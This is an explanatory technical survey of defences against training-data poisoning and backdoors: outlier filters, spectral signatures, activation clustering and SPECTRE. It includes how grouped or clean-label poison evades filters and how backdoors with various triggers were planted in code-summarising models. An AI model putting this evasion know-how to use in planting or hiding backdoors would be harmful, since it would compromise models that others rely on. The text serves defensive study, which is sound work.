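Koh and colleagues considered it unrealistic for an attacker to have enough control to add 30 examples for every 100 clean ones, so they allowed at most 3%. They tested the sphere and slab filters along with three others, each of which scores how suspicious a point is in a different way.

The loss filter trains a classifier on the whole dataset, including the poisoned points, and scores each point by its loss, so points that the classifier fits badly get high scores.

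The subspace filter relies on the fact that real data often lie close to a flat surface with far fewer dimensions than the full space. A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, finds the directions that account for most of the data. Koh and colleagues kept as many directions as they needed to leave 5% of the data's total squared length unexplained. If the columns of a matrix β hold those directions and I is the identity matrix, the score of a point x is

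‖(I − ββᵀ)x‖,

which is the length of the part of x that sticks out of the surface.

The nearest-neighbour filter scores a point by its distance to the fifth-closest point in the dataset, so isolated points get high scores.

Koh and colleagues fitted each filter to the poisoned training set and removed the 5% of points in each class with the highest scores. Poison made up 2.9% of the combined set. If the poison was spread evenly across the classes, a filter that scored every poisoned point above every clean one would have removed all of it.

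They tested each attack against the five filters separately and scored it by the damage it did against the filter that stopped it best. By that measure, 3% poisoned data raised the test error from 3% to 24% on Enron and from 12% to 29% on IMDB. All three of their methods for computing attacks raised the error on Enron to at least 18%, and 1% poisoned data was enough to raise it to 13%. The attacks did less damage on the image datasets, where the error rose from 1% to 8% on Dogfish and hardly changed on MNIST-1-7.

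### Why grouped poison looks normal

An outlier filter flags points that are unlike the others. This works well for independent errors, such as faulty sensor readings, because two of them are unlikely to resemble each other. But a single attacker can create all the poisoned points and make them resemble each other.

If several poisoned points lie close together, each has near neighbours and gets a low nearest-neighbour score, even if the whole group is far from the clean data. The subspace filter is more likely to treat the direction of a group as normal than that of a single point. The loss filter has a similar weakness, because a classifier that fits one point in a group also fits the rest, which reduces its loss more than fitting an isolated point would.

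Grouping might be expected to cost the attacker something, since spread-out points could influence the classifier in more varied ways. The two-point theorem of Koh and colleagues shows that it costs nothing under certain conditions. The defender must train a two-class support vector machine or a similar model such as logistic regression. The feasible set must be fixed, and within each class it must be convex, which means that any point on a straight line between two permitted points is also permitted. Then any model that an attacker can produce with some number of poisoned points can also be produced with no more points, all of them at just two positions, one in each class. (The proof allows fractions of a point, which a real attacker would have to round.)

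The conditions do not fit every filter in the tests. The nearest-neighbour filter's feasible set is not convex, but grouped points still pass that filter. The other four filters have convex feasible sets, but these shift when the poisoned points move. Koh and colleagues expect the shift to favour the attacker but did not prove it. Deleting repeated points would be a weak defence, because slightly different copies have nearly the same effect.

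### Which filters helped

Grouping poisoned points together does not help them evade the sphere and slab filters, because a small amount of poison cannot move a class mean far however it is arranged. Koh and colleagues considered the sphere the only essential filter of the five, because it limits how far away a poisoned point can be. The slab reduced the error by a few percentage points on every dataset. On Dogfish with 1% poison, for example, the error was 5% with the slab and 8% without it. The subspace and nearest-neighbour filters contributed almost nothing.

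The loss filter is harder to judge. It held the error on Enron to 10% against an improved version of the 2017 attack, because that attack's poison had a high loss. Koh and colleagues' newer attacks got past it by keeping the loss on the poison low, but these attacks were designed for an attacker who knew how the defender would train. When the defender used a different loss function, or stopped training earlier than the attacker expected, the loss filter again prevented much of the damage, while the other filters did no better than before. A defender should not rely on the attacker not knowing these details, but the result suggests that attacks on the loss filter are easier to get wrong than attacks on the other filters.

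The filters also failed for different reasons at 3% and 30% poison. On MNIST-1-7 with 30% poison, one of Koh and colleagues' attacks raised the error by 1.1 percentage points when it treated the filter as fixed, and by 7.5 points when it accounted for how the poison would shift the filter. On Enron with 3% poison, accounting for the shift added only a few percentage points of error to an attack that already worked. The Enron filters failed mainly because they accepted some harmful examples even before the poison shifted them.

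### What a trusted sample changes

If a defender fits the filter to a trusted clean sample, poison cannot move the class means. An unlimited trusted sample would give the defender an oracle filter. On MNIST-1-7 with 30% poison, the error was at most 4% with an oracle filter, compared with 40% when the filter was fitted to the poisoned data, which indicates how much a trusted sample could help. It would not have been enough on IMDB, where 3% poison nearly doubled the error despite an oracle filter.

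Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri tested filters of this kind in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*. They fitted sphere and slab filters to a clean initial dataset and then trained a linear classifier on a stream of examples, updating it after each one. Their datasets included MNIST-1-7 and a version of IMDB reduced to 100 features. For comparison, they also tested a filter that limited only the length of each input vector and ignored the class means.

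In one set of tests, the attacker knew the whole stream and tried to reverse the classifier by inserting up to 200 examples anywhere in the stream. Wang and colleagues proved that the limit on length never prevents this, and that the number of poisoned examples needed grows only slowly as the attacker aims for greater precision. Sphere and slab filters can prevent it if they are tight enough. Whether they do depends largely on whether they let through points on all sides of the origin, where every feature is zero. Each update moves the model's weights along the line between the origin and the new example, so a filter that permits such points lets an attacker push the weights in any direction. The slab filter was the strongest of the three and could still block the attack when it was loose enough to keep 70–80% of the clean examples.

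In a more realistic set of tests, the attacker supplied 10% of the stream, at random positions, and tried to cause errors throughout. The slab filter again did best. The error was usually lowest when a filter kept 70% or 90% of the clean examples. Looser filters let in more poison, and stricter ones threw away so much clean data that the classifier learned slowly.

IMDB was again the hardest dataset to protect. Wang and colleagues explain this with two invented problems in which the attacker adds one poisoned example for every ten clean ones and the defender only limits the length of the inputs. In the easier problem, each input is either +1 or −1 and the label is its sign. One clean example is enough to learn this rule, and the attacker cannot cause errors on more than 10% of the clean examples. The harder problem has 10,000 features, and each clean example gives information about only one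 of them. The attacker can almost certainly cause errors on at least half of the first million clean examples in this problem, because the poison acts faster than the classifier can learn.

Wang and colleagues did not run the same filters with poisoned class means, so their results do not show how much of the protection came from the clean initial data. The results also do not show how much trusted data a defender needs. Koh and colleagues point out that a defender with plenty of trusted data could train on that alone, but they left open whether a small trusted sample could stop an attack without making the filter reject clean examples unlike the sample. Clean-label poison could also get into the trusted sample, because the people checking it would see nothing wrong.

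Defences for neural networks differ in how much trusted data they use. According to *SAGE* (2026), some use 100 verified examples, while one called De-Pois uses 20% of the training set by default. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, that is 10,000 images. De-Pois's accuracy falls from about 0.9 to 0.7 as the trusted share shrinks towards 0.5%, or 250 images. Its F1 score, which combines the share of poisoned examples found with the share of flagged examples that are poisoned, falls by about the same amount.

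*SAGE* cites an evaluation of five criteria for picking out clean CIFAR-10 images without trusted data, in which several did worse than random selection against at least one attack. Filters that have no trusted sample also tend to discard a lot of clean data to catch the poison.

### Later tests

Suya and colleagues revisited the sphere and slab filters in 2023, running the best available attacks with and without them. They also compared the poisoned examples with the clean data.

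| Dataset and poison | Error without poison: no filter | Error without poison: filtered | Error with poison: no filter | Error with poison: filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7, 10% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 8.9% | 3.4% |
| Dogfish, 3% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 9.5% | 5.5% |
| Enron, 3% | 2.9% | 3.2% | 34.8% | 28.8% |

The filters helped on all three datasets, but they were least effective on Enron, where help was most needed. Filtering also doubled the error on MNIST-1-7 when there was no attack, so a defender who is unlikely to face one might reasonably choose not to filter.

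Filters have also done badly in regression, where a model predicts a number instead of a class. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, studied an attacker who wants to do damage while keeping the poison inconspicuous. This attacker knows the training data and the model but not which defence is in use, yet the existing defences still failed. One of them, TRIM, works much like the loss filter, repeatedly training on the points that the model fits best. In some cases, a defended model did worse than an undefended one.

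Most of these defences also require the defender to specify in advance what fraction of the training set is poisoned. Defenders rarely know this, and a wrong guess can make the model worse even if there is no poison. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose a filter that does not need this figure. It rejects points by comparing them with the range of values that are plausible under the model. It did better than earlier defences when there was a lot of inconspicuous poison.

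They also disagree with Koh and colleagues about how much data an attacker is likely to control. Training data for industrial models often come from sensors made by only a few suppliers, so an attacker who finds a flaw in one device can exploit it in many others with little extra effort. Such an attacker can poison many points slightly instead of a few points severely. If that is a realistic threat, the collapse of data-dependent filters at 30% poison also matters in practice.

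Another approach is to change the features instead of the filter. Suya and colleagues trained linear classifiers to distinguish trucks from ships, using representations taken from neural networks at various stages of training. Networks that had trained for longer, or had more layers, separated the two classes more relative to their spread, and poison then did less damage. The correlation between this separation and the increase in error from poisoning was −0.98. However, these networks had been trained on clean images. If a defender's network has been trained on poisoned data, its representations may not separate the classes in the same way.

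## Spectral signatures: finding backdoor examples along the direction of greatest variance

Planting a backdoor through poisoned data changes a network's representations, which can help the defender. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) let a network learn the backdoor and then searched its representations for the examples responsible. Their method finds the direction along which the representations vary most and removes the examples that lie furthest out along it. They call the extra variance that the poisoned examples add in this direction a spectral signature. The subspace filter that Koh and colleagues tested works the opposite way, removing points that stick out of the main directions of the data.

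### Why pixels are not enough

A small trigger adds much less variance to the pixel values than ordinary differences between photographs do. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers, and a one-pixel trigger changes three of them. If the values run from 0 to 1, turning a black pixel white moves the image by about 1.7 units. When one image in eleven carries that mark, it adds about 0.25 to the variance along the direction of the change. By comparison, if the average brightness of a picture varies with a standard deviation of 0.1, that alone produces a variance of about 31 along the direction in which all the pixels brighten together.

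The poisoned images also show the wrong object for their label, such as an aeroplane labelled "bird", but the pixels vary so much between images of the same class that this does not distinguish the poisoned ones either.

Training enlarges the difference between poisoned and clean images. To fit an aeroplane labelled "bird", the network has to respond to something in the picture that predicts the label, and the trigger does so most reliably. Weights that react strongly to the trigger reduce the loss, so the later layers can come to respond strongly to a tiny mark. Tran and colleagues offer this as an intuition, which they support with experiments but don't prove.

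One experiment compared 5,000 correctly labelled images with 500 poisoned ones that had the same label. The comparison used the length of each vector, its projection onto a random direction and its projection onto the direction of greatest variance, for both the pixels and the representations. Only the projection onto the direction of greatest variance in the representations separated the groups clearly. The lengths of the representations differed somewhat but overlapped a lot. The full method also failed on raw pixels, even without the random flips and shifts of training images that would have moved the trigger around.

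### The algorithm

The defender needs the training set and an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples, but no clean sample. The steps are:

1. Train a network on the whole training set, including any poison.
2. Take all the examples with one label and record the representation R(xᵢ) of each, usually from one of the last layers.
3. Compute the mean representation R̂ and subtract it from each one.
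4. Find v, the direction of length 1 along which the centred representations vary most. This is the top right singular vector of the matrix that has one centred representation in each row.
5. Give each example the score τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̂)·v)², its squared distance from the mean along v.
6. Remove the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the upper limit (the "top 1.5ε").
7. Do the same for every other label, then train a new network from scratch on the remaining data.

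The method analyzes each label separately so that the large differences between classes don't hide the poisoned examples. It squares each example's projection onto v, the direction of greatest variance, because the calculation doesn't reveal whether the poisoned examples lie toward the positive or negative end. After the suspicious examples are removed, retraining has to start from random weights, since the old network contains the backdoor. Although the method uses a network's internal activations, it produces a list of suspicious training examples and doesn't determine whether the network has a backdoor.

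### How far apart the groups must be

Suppose that a share ε of the whole class is poisoned. Let Σ_D and Σ_W be the covariance matrices of the clean and poisoned representations, and let Δ be the difference between their means. The covariance matrix of the whole class is then

Σ = (1 − ε)Σ_D + εΣ_W + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ.

The terms with Σ_D and Σ_W describe the spread within each group. The last term, the spectral signature, comes from the gap between the groups and adds a variance of ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² along Δ and none at right angles to it. The class mean lies between the two group means, ε‖Δ‖ from the clean one and (1 − ε)‖Δ‖ from the poisoned one, and averaging the squares of these distances over the class gives this variance.

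Tran and colleagues use this to give a condition under which the method works. Assume that neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction, and that ε is less than one half. If

‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

then some cut-off distance from the class mean along v separates the groups almost completely. Less than a share ε of the clean examples lies beyond it, and less than a share ε of the poisoned examples lies within it.

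The proof begins by showing that v points roughly along Δ. The variance along Δ is at least ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖², and the variance along v must be at least as large, because v is the direction of greatest variance. The spread within the groups can supply no more than σ² of it. The gap between the groups must supply the rest:

ε(1 − ε)(v·Δ)² ≥ ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² − σ².

Under the condition, this makes (v·Δ)² at least two thirds of ‖Δ‖², and so at least 4σ²/ε. The two means are therefore at least 2σ/√ε apart along v.

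The rest of the argument uses Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance. No more than 1/k² of the points can lie more than k standard deviations from their mean. With k = 1/√ε, all but a share ε of each group lies within σ/√ε of its own mean, which leaves a margin between the groups for a cut-off. The scores are measured from the class mean, which lies slightly to one side of the clean mean, and this reduces the margin. The constant 6 keeps the margin large enough up to an ε of about 5%, but for larger shares this sketch would need a somewhat larger constant. Tran and colleagues did not try to find the best constant and note that a different one would not change what the result means.

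With σ = 1, the means must be about 11 apart when 5% of the class is poisoned, and about 245 apart when 0.01% is. Rarer poison needs a larger gap because each poisoned point has to contribute more to the variance. This is a problem for defenders of large datasets, because a hundred poisoned examples are 5% of a class of 2,000 but 0.01% of a class of 1,000,000. If an attacker needs the same number of examples regardless of dataset size, as Souly and colleagues found for language models, the gap this condition requires grows with the square root of the class size.

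The condition also applies to whole distributions, but a defender has only a sample. The version for samples replaces 6 with 10 and requires the number of poisoned examples to grow at least in proportion to the number of dimensions in the representation. A few dozen poisoned examples in a representation with thousands of dimensions would probably not meet this requirement.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the earlier example, 1% poison lying 10 units from the clean mean roughly doubled the variance in that direction. If the clean examples have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, the condition requires a gap of about 24. Yet even with a gap of 10, v points toward the poison, which lies nearly 10 standard deviations from the mean. The condition is stricter than this example needs because it relies on Chebyshev's inequality, which allows for distributions with far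 more extreme points than most real data have.

Tran and colleagues' measurements also do not meet the condition. For aeroplanes labelled "bird", their figures imply a gap of about 68 between the means, assuming 500 poisoned images were added to 5,000 clean ones. The clean representations had a standard deviation of about 17 in their direction of greatest variance, so the condition requires a gap of about 137. Yet in their main set of tests, the filter never left more than 7 of 500 poisoned images in the bird class.

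### Results on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one class, equal to 5% or 10% of its clean images. The trigger was a single pixel, an X shape or an L shape, in a chosen position and colour. They ran 18 such attacks at both levels on a residual network, a standard design for image recognition, and took the representations from near its end. They measured success by putting the trigger on 1,000 test images and counting how many received the attacker's label. The table gives some of the results, including the weakest.

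| Target class | Poisoned images added | Success before filtering | Poisoned images left | Success after retraining | Same images, network trained on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 250 | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Bird | 500 | 89.8% | 7 | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Cat | 250 | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Frog | 250 | 88.8% | 10 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Horse | 250 | 99.8% | 0 | 1.0% | 0.8% |

The filter removed every poisoned image in 20 of the 36 runs. After retraining, the backdoor's success rate was never more than 1.5 percentage points higher than on a network trained on clean data. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed between 92% and 93%.

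The filter left the most poisoned images where the backdoor was weakest. This fits the intuition about training, since a network that has only partly learned the trigger is likely to respond to it less strongly. It also makes the filter's failures less serious. In the first row of the table, the 57 poisoned images that remained were too few to plant a working backdoor.

Poisoned examples should be harder to find in a class that contains several kinds of object, because the clean examples vary more. Tran and colleagues tested this by merging cats and dogs into a class called "pets", then poisoning the data with either cars labelled as pets or pets labelled as cars. The filter left at most 6 poisoned images in any of 16 runs, and the backdoor's success rate after retraining was at most 0.3%. But cats and dogs are similar, so this is a milder test than a class gathered from many unrelated sources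 would be.

Other researchers could not always reproduce the results with 250 images. In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) reran the filter on truck images that had a one-pixel trigger and were labelled "deer". The filter reduced the attack's success rate from 94.2% to 0.4% with 500 poisoned images, but only from 89.0% to 88.0% with 250. They found that v can align with ordinary variation among the clean images instead of with the poison. Their own method tries to correct this by first estimating the clean covariance.

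### What it costs to guess the amount of poison

The filter removes a fixed number of images from each class. If the defender correctly expects 500 poisoned images, the filter removes 750 from the poisoned class, of which at least 250 are clean. It also removes 750 from each of the other nine classes, because the defender does not know which class the attacker chose. In total, it removes at least 7,000 clean images, or 14% of the original training set. Tran and colleagues saw almost no loss of accuracy from their filtering, but when Khaddaj and colleagues ran the method against eight attacks, accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points each time.

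If the defender underestimates the number of poisoned images, the backdoor can survive. A defender who expects 250 poisoned images when there are 500 removes 375 images from the class, so at least 125 poisoned images remain even if the ranking is perfect. In tests by Hayase and colleagues, 125 poisoned images were enough for a 63% success rate. Overestimating the number removes more clean images than necessary. The number of images removed also does not show whether there was an attack, since the filter removes the same number from a clean class.

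The ranking itself is little better than chance when poison makes up about half of a class. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, poisoned 1%, 5% and 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set, using a small white square as the trigger. All the poison went into one class, so it made up about 9%, 33% and 50% of that class. The chance that a random poisoned image would score higher than a random clean one was 0.93, 0.81 and 0.55, where guessing gives 0.5. At the highest poisoning level, the backdoor worked 97% of the time.

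Tamang does not explain this collapse, but it follows from how the score is computed. When half the class is poisoned, the class mean lies midway between the two groups, so both are equally far from it and receive similar squared scores. The variance that the gap adds, ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖², is also greatest at this point, so the filter finds the right direction most easily when the scores along it do not separate the groups. If more than half the class were poisoned, the clean images would get the higher scores and the defender would delete them instead.

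The drop from 0.93 to 0.81 is less worrying than it looks because Tamang ranked each image only against others with the same label. High-ranking clean images from the other nine classes therefore lowered the filter's score. A perfect ranking within the poisoned class would have scored only about 0.96, 0.85 and 0.78 at the three levels. The filter scored close to these maximums until half the class was poisoned.

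### Poison that does not stand out

In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020) tested the filter against clean-label poison made by feature collision. The poisoned images did not show the trigger, but their representations resembled those of images that did. The attack reduced the accuracy of two-class classifiers on images with the trigger from 99% to 44%, averaged over ten pairs of classes.

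Saha and colleagues tested the filter on target classes that each had 800 clean images and 100 poisoned ones. They told the defender which class was poisoned and had the filter remove 135 images from it. In eight of the ten pairs, none of the removed images was poisoned. In the other two, the filter removed 55 and 8 of the 100 poisoned images.

Picking 135 images at random would have removed 15 poisoned ones on average, so in most pairs the filter did much worse than chance. The poisoned images must have been closer to the class mean along v than many clean images were. Saha and colleagues say the filter failed because the poisoned and clean images differed so little in their plots of the representations.

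The way they trained the network probably matters too. They took a network that other researchers had already trained on a large image collection, kept its weights fixed and trained only the final layer on the poisoned data. The representations below that layer never adapted to the poison, so the process that is supposed to enlarge the signature could not happen. Many people reuse networks this way, so the failure matters in practice. But the test doesn't show whether the filter would find the same poison in a network trained on it from the start.

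### Code models and the choice of settings

Researchers have since applied the method to models trained on code, with much less success than on CIFAR-10. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2026) investigated whether poor settings were the cause. Their models wrote short descriptions of Python functions. If a function contained the trigger, the backdoored model described it as safely loading something from disk. A "fixed" trigger was always the same piece of code, which had no effect on what the function did; a "grammatical" trigger varied that code at random; and an "adaptive" trigger depended on the function around it. Without a defence, every attack succeeded 100% of the time, even when only 1% of the whole training set was poisoned.

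Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi proposed the usual setting for code, which scores examples along the ten directions of greatest variance instead of one. It keeps the quota of 1.5 times the number of poisoned examples. Le and colleagues compared this setting with alternatives that used between 1 and 50 directions, representations from two different models, and quotas of 10% or 15% of the data. They ran 252 combinations across nine attacks. The table gives the attack success rate after filtering and retraining with the usual setting and with the best one they found.

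| Trigger | 1% poison | 5% poison | 10% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0%, 0% | 98%, 28% | 100%, 42% |
| Grammatical | 0%, 0% | 100%, 4% | 100%, 99% |
| Adaptive | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 39%, 14% |

Another setting worked better than the usual one against five of the nine attacks. (Le and colleagues count six, but one of those is a tie at 0%.) In the other four, the usual setting had already eliminated the backdoor. The choice of setting therefore explains part of the poor record on code, although no setting Le and colleagues tried did much against the grammatical trigger at a 10% poisoning rate.

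The number of directions made the most difference when poison was rare. At 1% poison, the attack still succeeded 98% of the time on average in settings with one to three directions, compared with 11% in settings with ten or more. The covariance formula suggests this is because the poison adds too little variance to produce the top direction when ε is small, though its signature may still appear in later directions. Le and colleagues recommend using few directions when there is more poison, but the evidence for this is weak, because the average differences were only about 6 and 2 percentage points, less than the uncertainty in the averages.

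Removing most of the poisoned examples did not always stop the attack. In the best runs at a 5% poisoning rate, examples with the fixed trigger made up about 0.17% of the data left after filtering, and the attack still succeeded 28% of the time. With the adaptive trigger, about twice that share remained, but the attack never succeeded.

A defender would struggle to find these better settings. Le and colleagues identified them by retraining a model for each one and testing it with the trigger, which a defender does not have. The best number of directions also depends on the amount of poison, which the defender doesn't know. They suggest that a model doing much better on the defender's own test data than on published benchmarks could be a sign of heavy poisoning, but this works only if the test data is also poisoned. When they tried a newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder, with 1% poison, increasing the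 number of directions from 10 to 50 halved the success rates of the grammatical and adaptive triggers, to 50% and 12.5%, but the fixed trigger still worked every time.

Not every study found that extra directions help. *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* (2024) tested attacks on code-completion models and found that using more than one direction did not significantly improve precision, the share of flagged examples that are poisoned. Against one of the attacks, a defender would have had to remove the highest-scoring 60% of the training examples to catch 80% of the poisoned ones, compared with the 60% that removing the same number at random would have caught.

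Improta (2025) found in *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* that the method does even worse when the poison has no trigger. In these attacks, which are not backdoors in the sense used here, the attacker replaces secure code in the training set with insecure code that does the same job, so that the model later produces insecure code for similar requests. The attacker leaves the written request unchanged, and the poisoned examples have no common mark for the network to learn.

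Improta tested the filter on three models with a training set of about 1,200 examples, of which up to 20% were poisoned. The best F1 score was 0.34, at 20% poison, where the filter caught a quarter of the poisoned examples and half of its flags were wrong. This was partly because of its quota. The filter flagged about 10% of the data, so it could have caught at most half of the poison at that level. It also flagged 10% of the examples when none were poisoned. At 5% poison, the results for one model, CodeBERT, were exactly what random flagging would produce.

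A program that checks source code against a list of known security flaws did better, with an F1 score of 0.40 at a 5% poisoning rate and 0.70 at 20%. It needs no trained model and searches for the insecure code directly, so it doesn't depend on the poisoned examples looking unusual as a group.

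## Clustering and robust covariance estimates

The spectral filter fails when a class varies most in a direction unrelated to the poison. Defenders can instead look for the poisoned examples as a separate cluster of points. They can also first correct for the ordinary variation among clean examples, so that the poison accounts for most of the unusual variance that remains.

### Activation clustering

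Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, look for a separate group. They reason that a backdoored network gives the same label to a real speed-limit sign and to a stop sign with a sticker on it, but for different reasons. The real sign activates features of speed-limit signs, while the altered one activates features of stop signs together with the trigger. The two kinds of example should therefore form separate clusters in the network's representations. The method has four steps and needs no clean sample:

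1. Train a network on the whole training set and record the activations of its last hidden layer for every example.
2. Take one class at a time and reduce each representation to ten numbers. Chen and colleagues use independent component analysis, which looks for directions that vary independently of one another.
3. Split the class into two clusters with k-means. This algorithm assigns each point to the nearer of two centres, then moves the centres to make the total squared distance as small as it can.
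4. Decide whether either cluster is poisoned.

The last step is necessary because k-means returns two clusters even when the class is clean. The quickest test is cluster size. If the defender expects poison to make up less than some share of the class, a cluster smaller than that share is suspicious. The defender can also compute a silhouette score, which is high when points lie much closer to their own cluster than to the other one.

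The third test, exclusionary reclassification, takes longer because the defender has to train a new network without the suspect cluster. The new network then classifies the examples left out. Genuine examples mostly keep their label, while poisoned ones mostly receive the label of the class they came from. The defender divides the number that keep their label by the number assigned to the most common other class, and treats a ratio below 1 as a sign of poison.

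The clusters separated poisoned images from clean ones with 99.97% accuracy when poison made up 10% of each class of handwritten digits. Clustering the raw pixels was only 58.6% accurate. Chen and colleagues also separated poisoned from clean examples perfectly in a set of traffic signs and a set of film reviews.

Reclassification was the most reliable way to judge the clusters. The ratio was at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.5 for clean ones. Silhouette scores overlapped, ranging from 0.09 to 0.33 for poisoned classes and from 0.07 to 0.11 for clean ones. Clean classes usually split roughly in half, but some split 30 to 70, as a class with 30% poison would.

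Reclassification also reveals the likely true labels of the poisoned examples, which allows a quick repair. Chen and colleagues restored the original labels of the poisoned digits and continued training on those digits alone. This removed the backdoor after 14 passes through the relabelled digits, whereas retraining from scratch took 80 passes through the full dataset.

### When k-means finds the wrong two groups

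All these tests used classes in which poison made up 10% to 33% of the examples. When poison is rarer, k-means may reduce the variance within clusters more by splitting the clean examples in two than by separating them from the poison.

Suppose the clean examples follow a bell curve with standard deviation s in their widest direction, and the defender hasn't rescaled the representations. Cutting the class in half along that direction reduces the average squared distance to the cluster centers by about 0.64s². Separating out a poisoned share ε of the class, whose mean is a distance g from the clean mean, reduces it by ε(1 − ε)g². Separating the poison therefore reduces it more once g exceeds about 2.7s at 10% poison, or about 8s at 1% poison.

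Natural groups within a clean class make it harder for k-means to isolate poison. If the class consists of two equal groups a distance D apart, separating them reduces the mean squared distance to the cluster centers by D²/4. Poison that made up 1% of the class would have to lie about 5D from the clean mean for separating it to give a larger reduction.

Hayase and colleagues tested clustering against clean-label poison on CIFAR-10, where the target class has 5,000 clean images. They helped the method by identifying the cluster that contained the poison, then removed a fixed number of images from that cluster at random. In one series of attacks, this removed 140 of 250 poisoned images, 17 of 125 and 5 of 62.

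Chen and colleagues had anticipated the problem of natural groups. They merged 7s, 8s and 9s into one class, poisoned it with mislabelled 4s, 5s and 6s, and still separated the poison with 99.9% accuracy. Their explanation is that the network never had to learn the differences between 7s, 8s and 9s, which shared a label, but did have to distinguish all three from 4s, 5s and 6s.

A clean class can still fail the test. Tamang ran activation clustering on five networks trained on clean CIFAR-10 data from different random starting points. Three runs produced no false positives, but the other two flagged 1,731 and 1,499 of the 50,000 images. Tamang suspects that natural groups within the classes caused the false positives but did not confirm this.

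The size test also fails when there is too much poison. Tamang flagged the smaller cluster only if it held at most 35% of its class. This caught 92% of the poison when poison made up 1% of the whole CIFAR-10 training set, and 96% when it made up 5%. At 10%, poison filled half of the target class, and the method flagged nothing in any of the five runs. In a set of chest X-rays, the target class made up about 26% of the images before the attack, compared with 10% in CIFAR-10, so 10% poison filled only 28% of the class. There the method caught at least 466 of the 471 poisoned images in every run, with no false positives.

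### How ordinary variation hides poison

Hayase and colleagues' method, SPECTRE, returns to looking for extra variance. It corrects for the fact that clean examples vary far more in some directions than in others.

To illustrate the difficulty in two dimensions, suppose the clean examples of a class have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 horizontally and 1 vertically. Poison makes up 5% of the whole class, and all of it lies 8 units directly above the clean mean. That is eight vertical standard deviations away, so almost no clean examples should lie near it.

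The plain spectral filter would still miss the poison. The variance of the combined class is 95 horizontally and about 4 vertically, so the filter scores every example by its horizontal position. The poison lies exactly in the middle, so it receives the lowest scores in the class. The filter would delete only clean examples, which would raise the poison's share of the class.

Whitening rescales the data to make the variance equal in every direction. Here it means dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation. In general, the defender subtracts the mean and multiplies by the inverse square root of the covariance matrix. The result depends on whose variance the defender uses:

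| Treatment | Horizontal variance | Vertical variance | Direction of greatest variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 4 | Horizontal |
| Whitening with the combined covariance | 1 | 1 | None |
| Whitening with the clean covariance | 0.95 | 4 | Vertical |

Ordinary whitening removes the spectral signature because it uses the combined covariance, which includes the poison's contribution. Whitening with the clean covariance preserves the signature and shrinks the variation that obscured it.

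### Estimating clean statistics from poisoned data

The defender doesn't know which examples are clean, so SPECTRE needs estimates that a minority of poisoned points cannot move far. Such estimates are easy to find in one dimension. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that a single distant point can dominate an average, and recommends the median and the median absolute deviation, which is the median of the points' distances from their median.

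Applying these to each coordinate separately can miss poison that lies in a diagonal direction. A shift of one unit in each of 50 coordinates may look normal in any one of them, but it moves a point about 7 units along the diagonal.

Hayase and colleagues use an estimator that Diakonikolas and colleagues published in 2017. It assumes the clean data follow a multivariate Gaussian distribution, which determines how many points should lie far out in each direction. Broadly, the algorithm looks for an excess of distant points, discards some of them, recomputes the mean and covariance, and repeats until the remaining points fit the assumption. Given enough data, the covariance error is roughly proportional to ε log(1/ε), regardless of the number of dimensions.

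The amount of data needed for a robust covariance estimate grows with the square of the number of dimensions and with 1/ε². The CIFAR-10 representations had 4,096 dimensions, whose square is nearly 17 million, but each class had only 5,000 clean images. SPECTRE therefore first reduces the representations to the k directions in which the class varies most.

If k is too small, the reduced data may leave out the direction that separates the poison, but a larger k can include directions in which clean examples don't follow a bell curve, which makes the robust estimate fail. SPECTRE therefore tries a range of values. For each one, it removes the suspicious examples, whitens the whole class using the covariance of those that remain, and computes the average outlier score. It keeps the k with the highest average, because poison should stand out most when the remaining data are clean.

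This rule caught 98% of the poison on average across the attacks tested, and 87% in the worst case. With k fixed at 100, the average was 87% and the worst case 4%.

### The quantum entropy score

After whitening, SPECTRE gives each example a quantum entropy score. If h is an example's whitened representation and Σ̃ is the average of hhᵀ over the whole class, the score is

τ = hᵀQh / Tr(Q), where Q = exp( α(Σ̃ − I) / (‖Σ̃‖ − 1) ).

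Here I is the identity matrix, ‖Σ̃‖ is the greatest variance in any direction, and Tr(Q) is the sum of the diagonal entries of Q. The score is a weighted average of the squared distances along the different directions. The weight of a direction grows exponentially with its variance. (The name comes from an optimisation problem with a quantum entropy term, to which Q/Tr(Q) is the solution.)

The parameter α controls how strongly the score favours the directions with the most variance. At α = 0 all directions count equally, so the score depends only on the distance from the clean mean. As α grows without limit, only the top direction counts, as in the plain spectral method. Hayase and colleagues use α = 4 throughout.

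In the two-dimensional example, the whitened variances measured from the clean mean are 0.95 and 4.15. With α = 4, the vertical direction gets 98% of the weight. The poison, 8 units away, scores about 63, while clean examples score about 1 on average.

The combination matters more when poison spans several directions, which can happen when an attacker uses more than one trigger. If three directions have variances of 5, 4 and 1, their weights are about 72%, 27% and 1%. A score based on only the top direction would ignore poison along the second.

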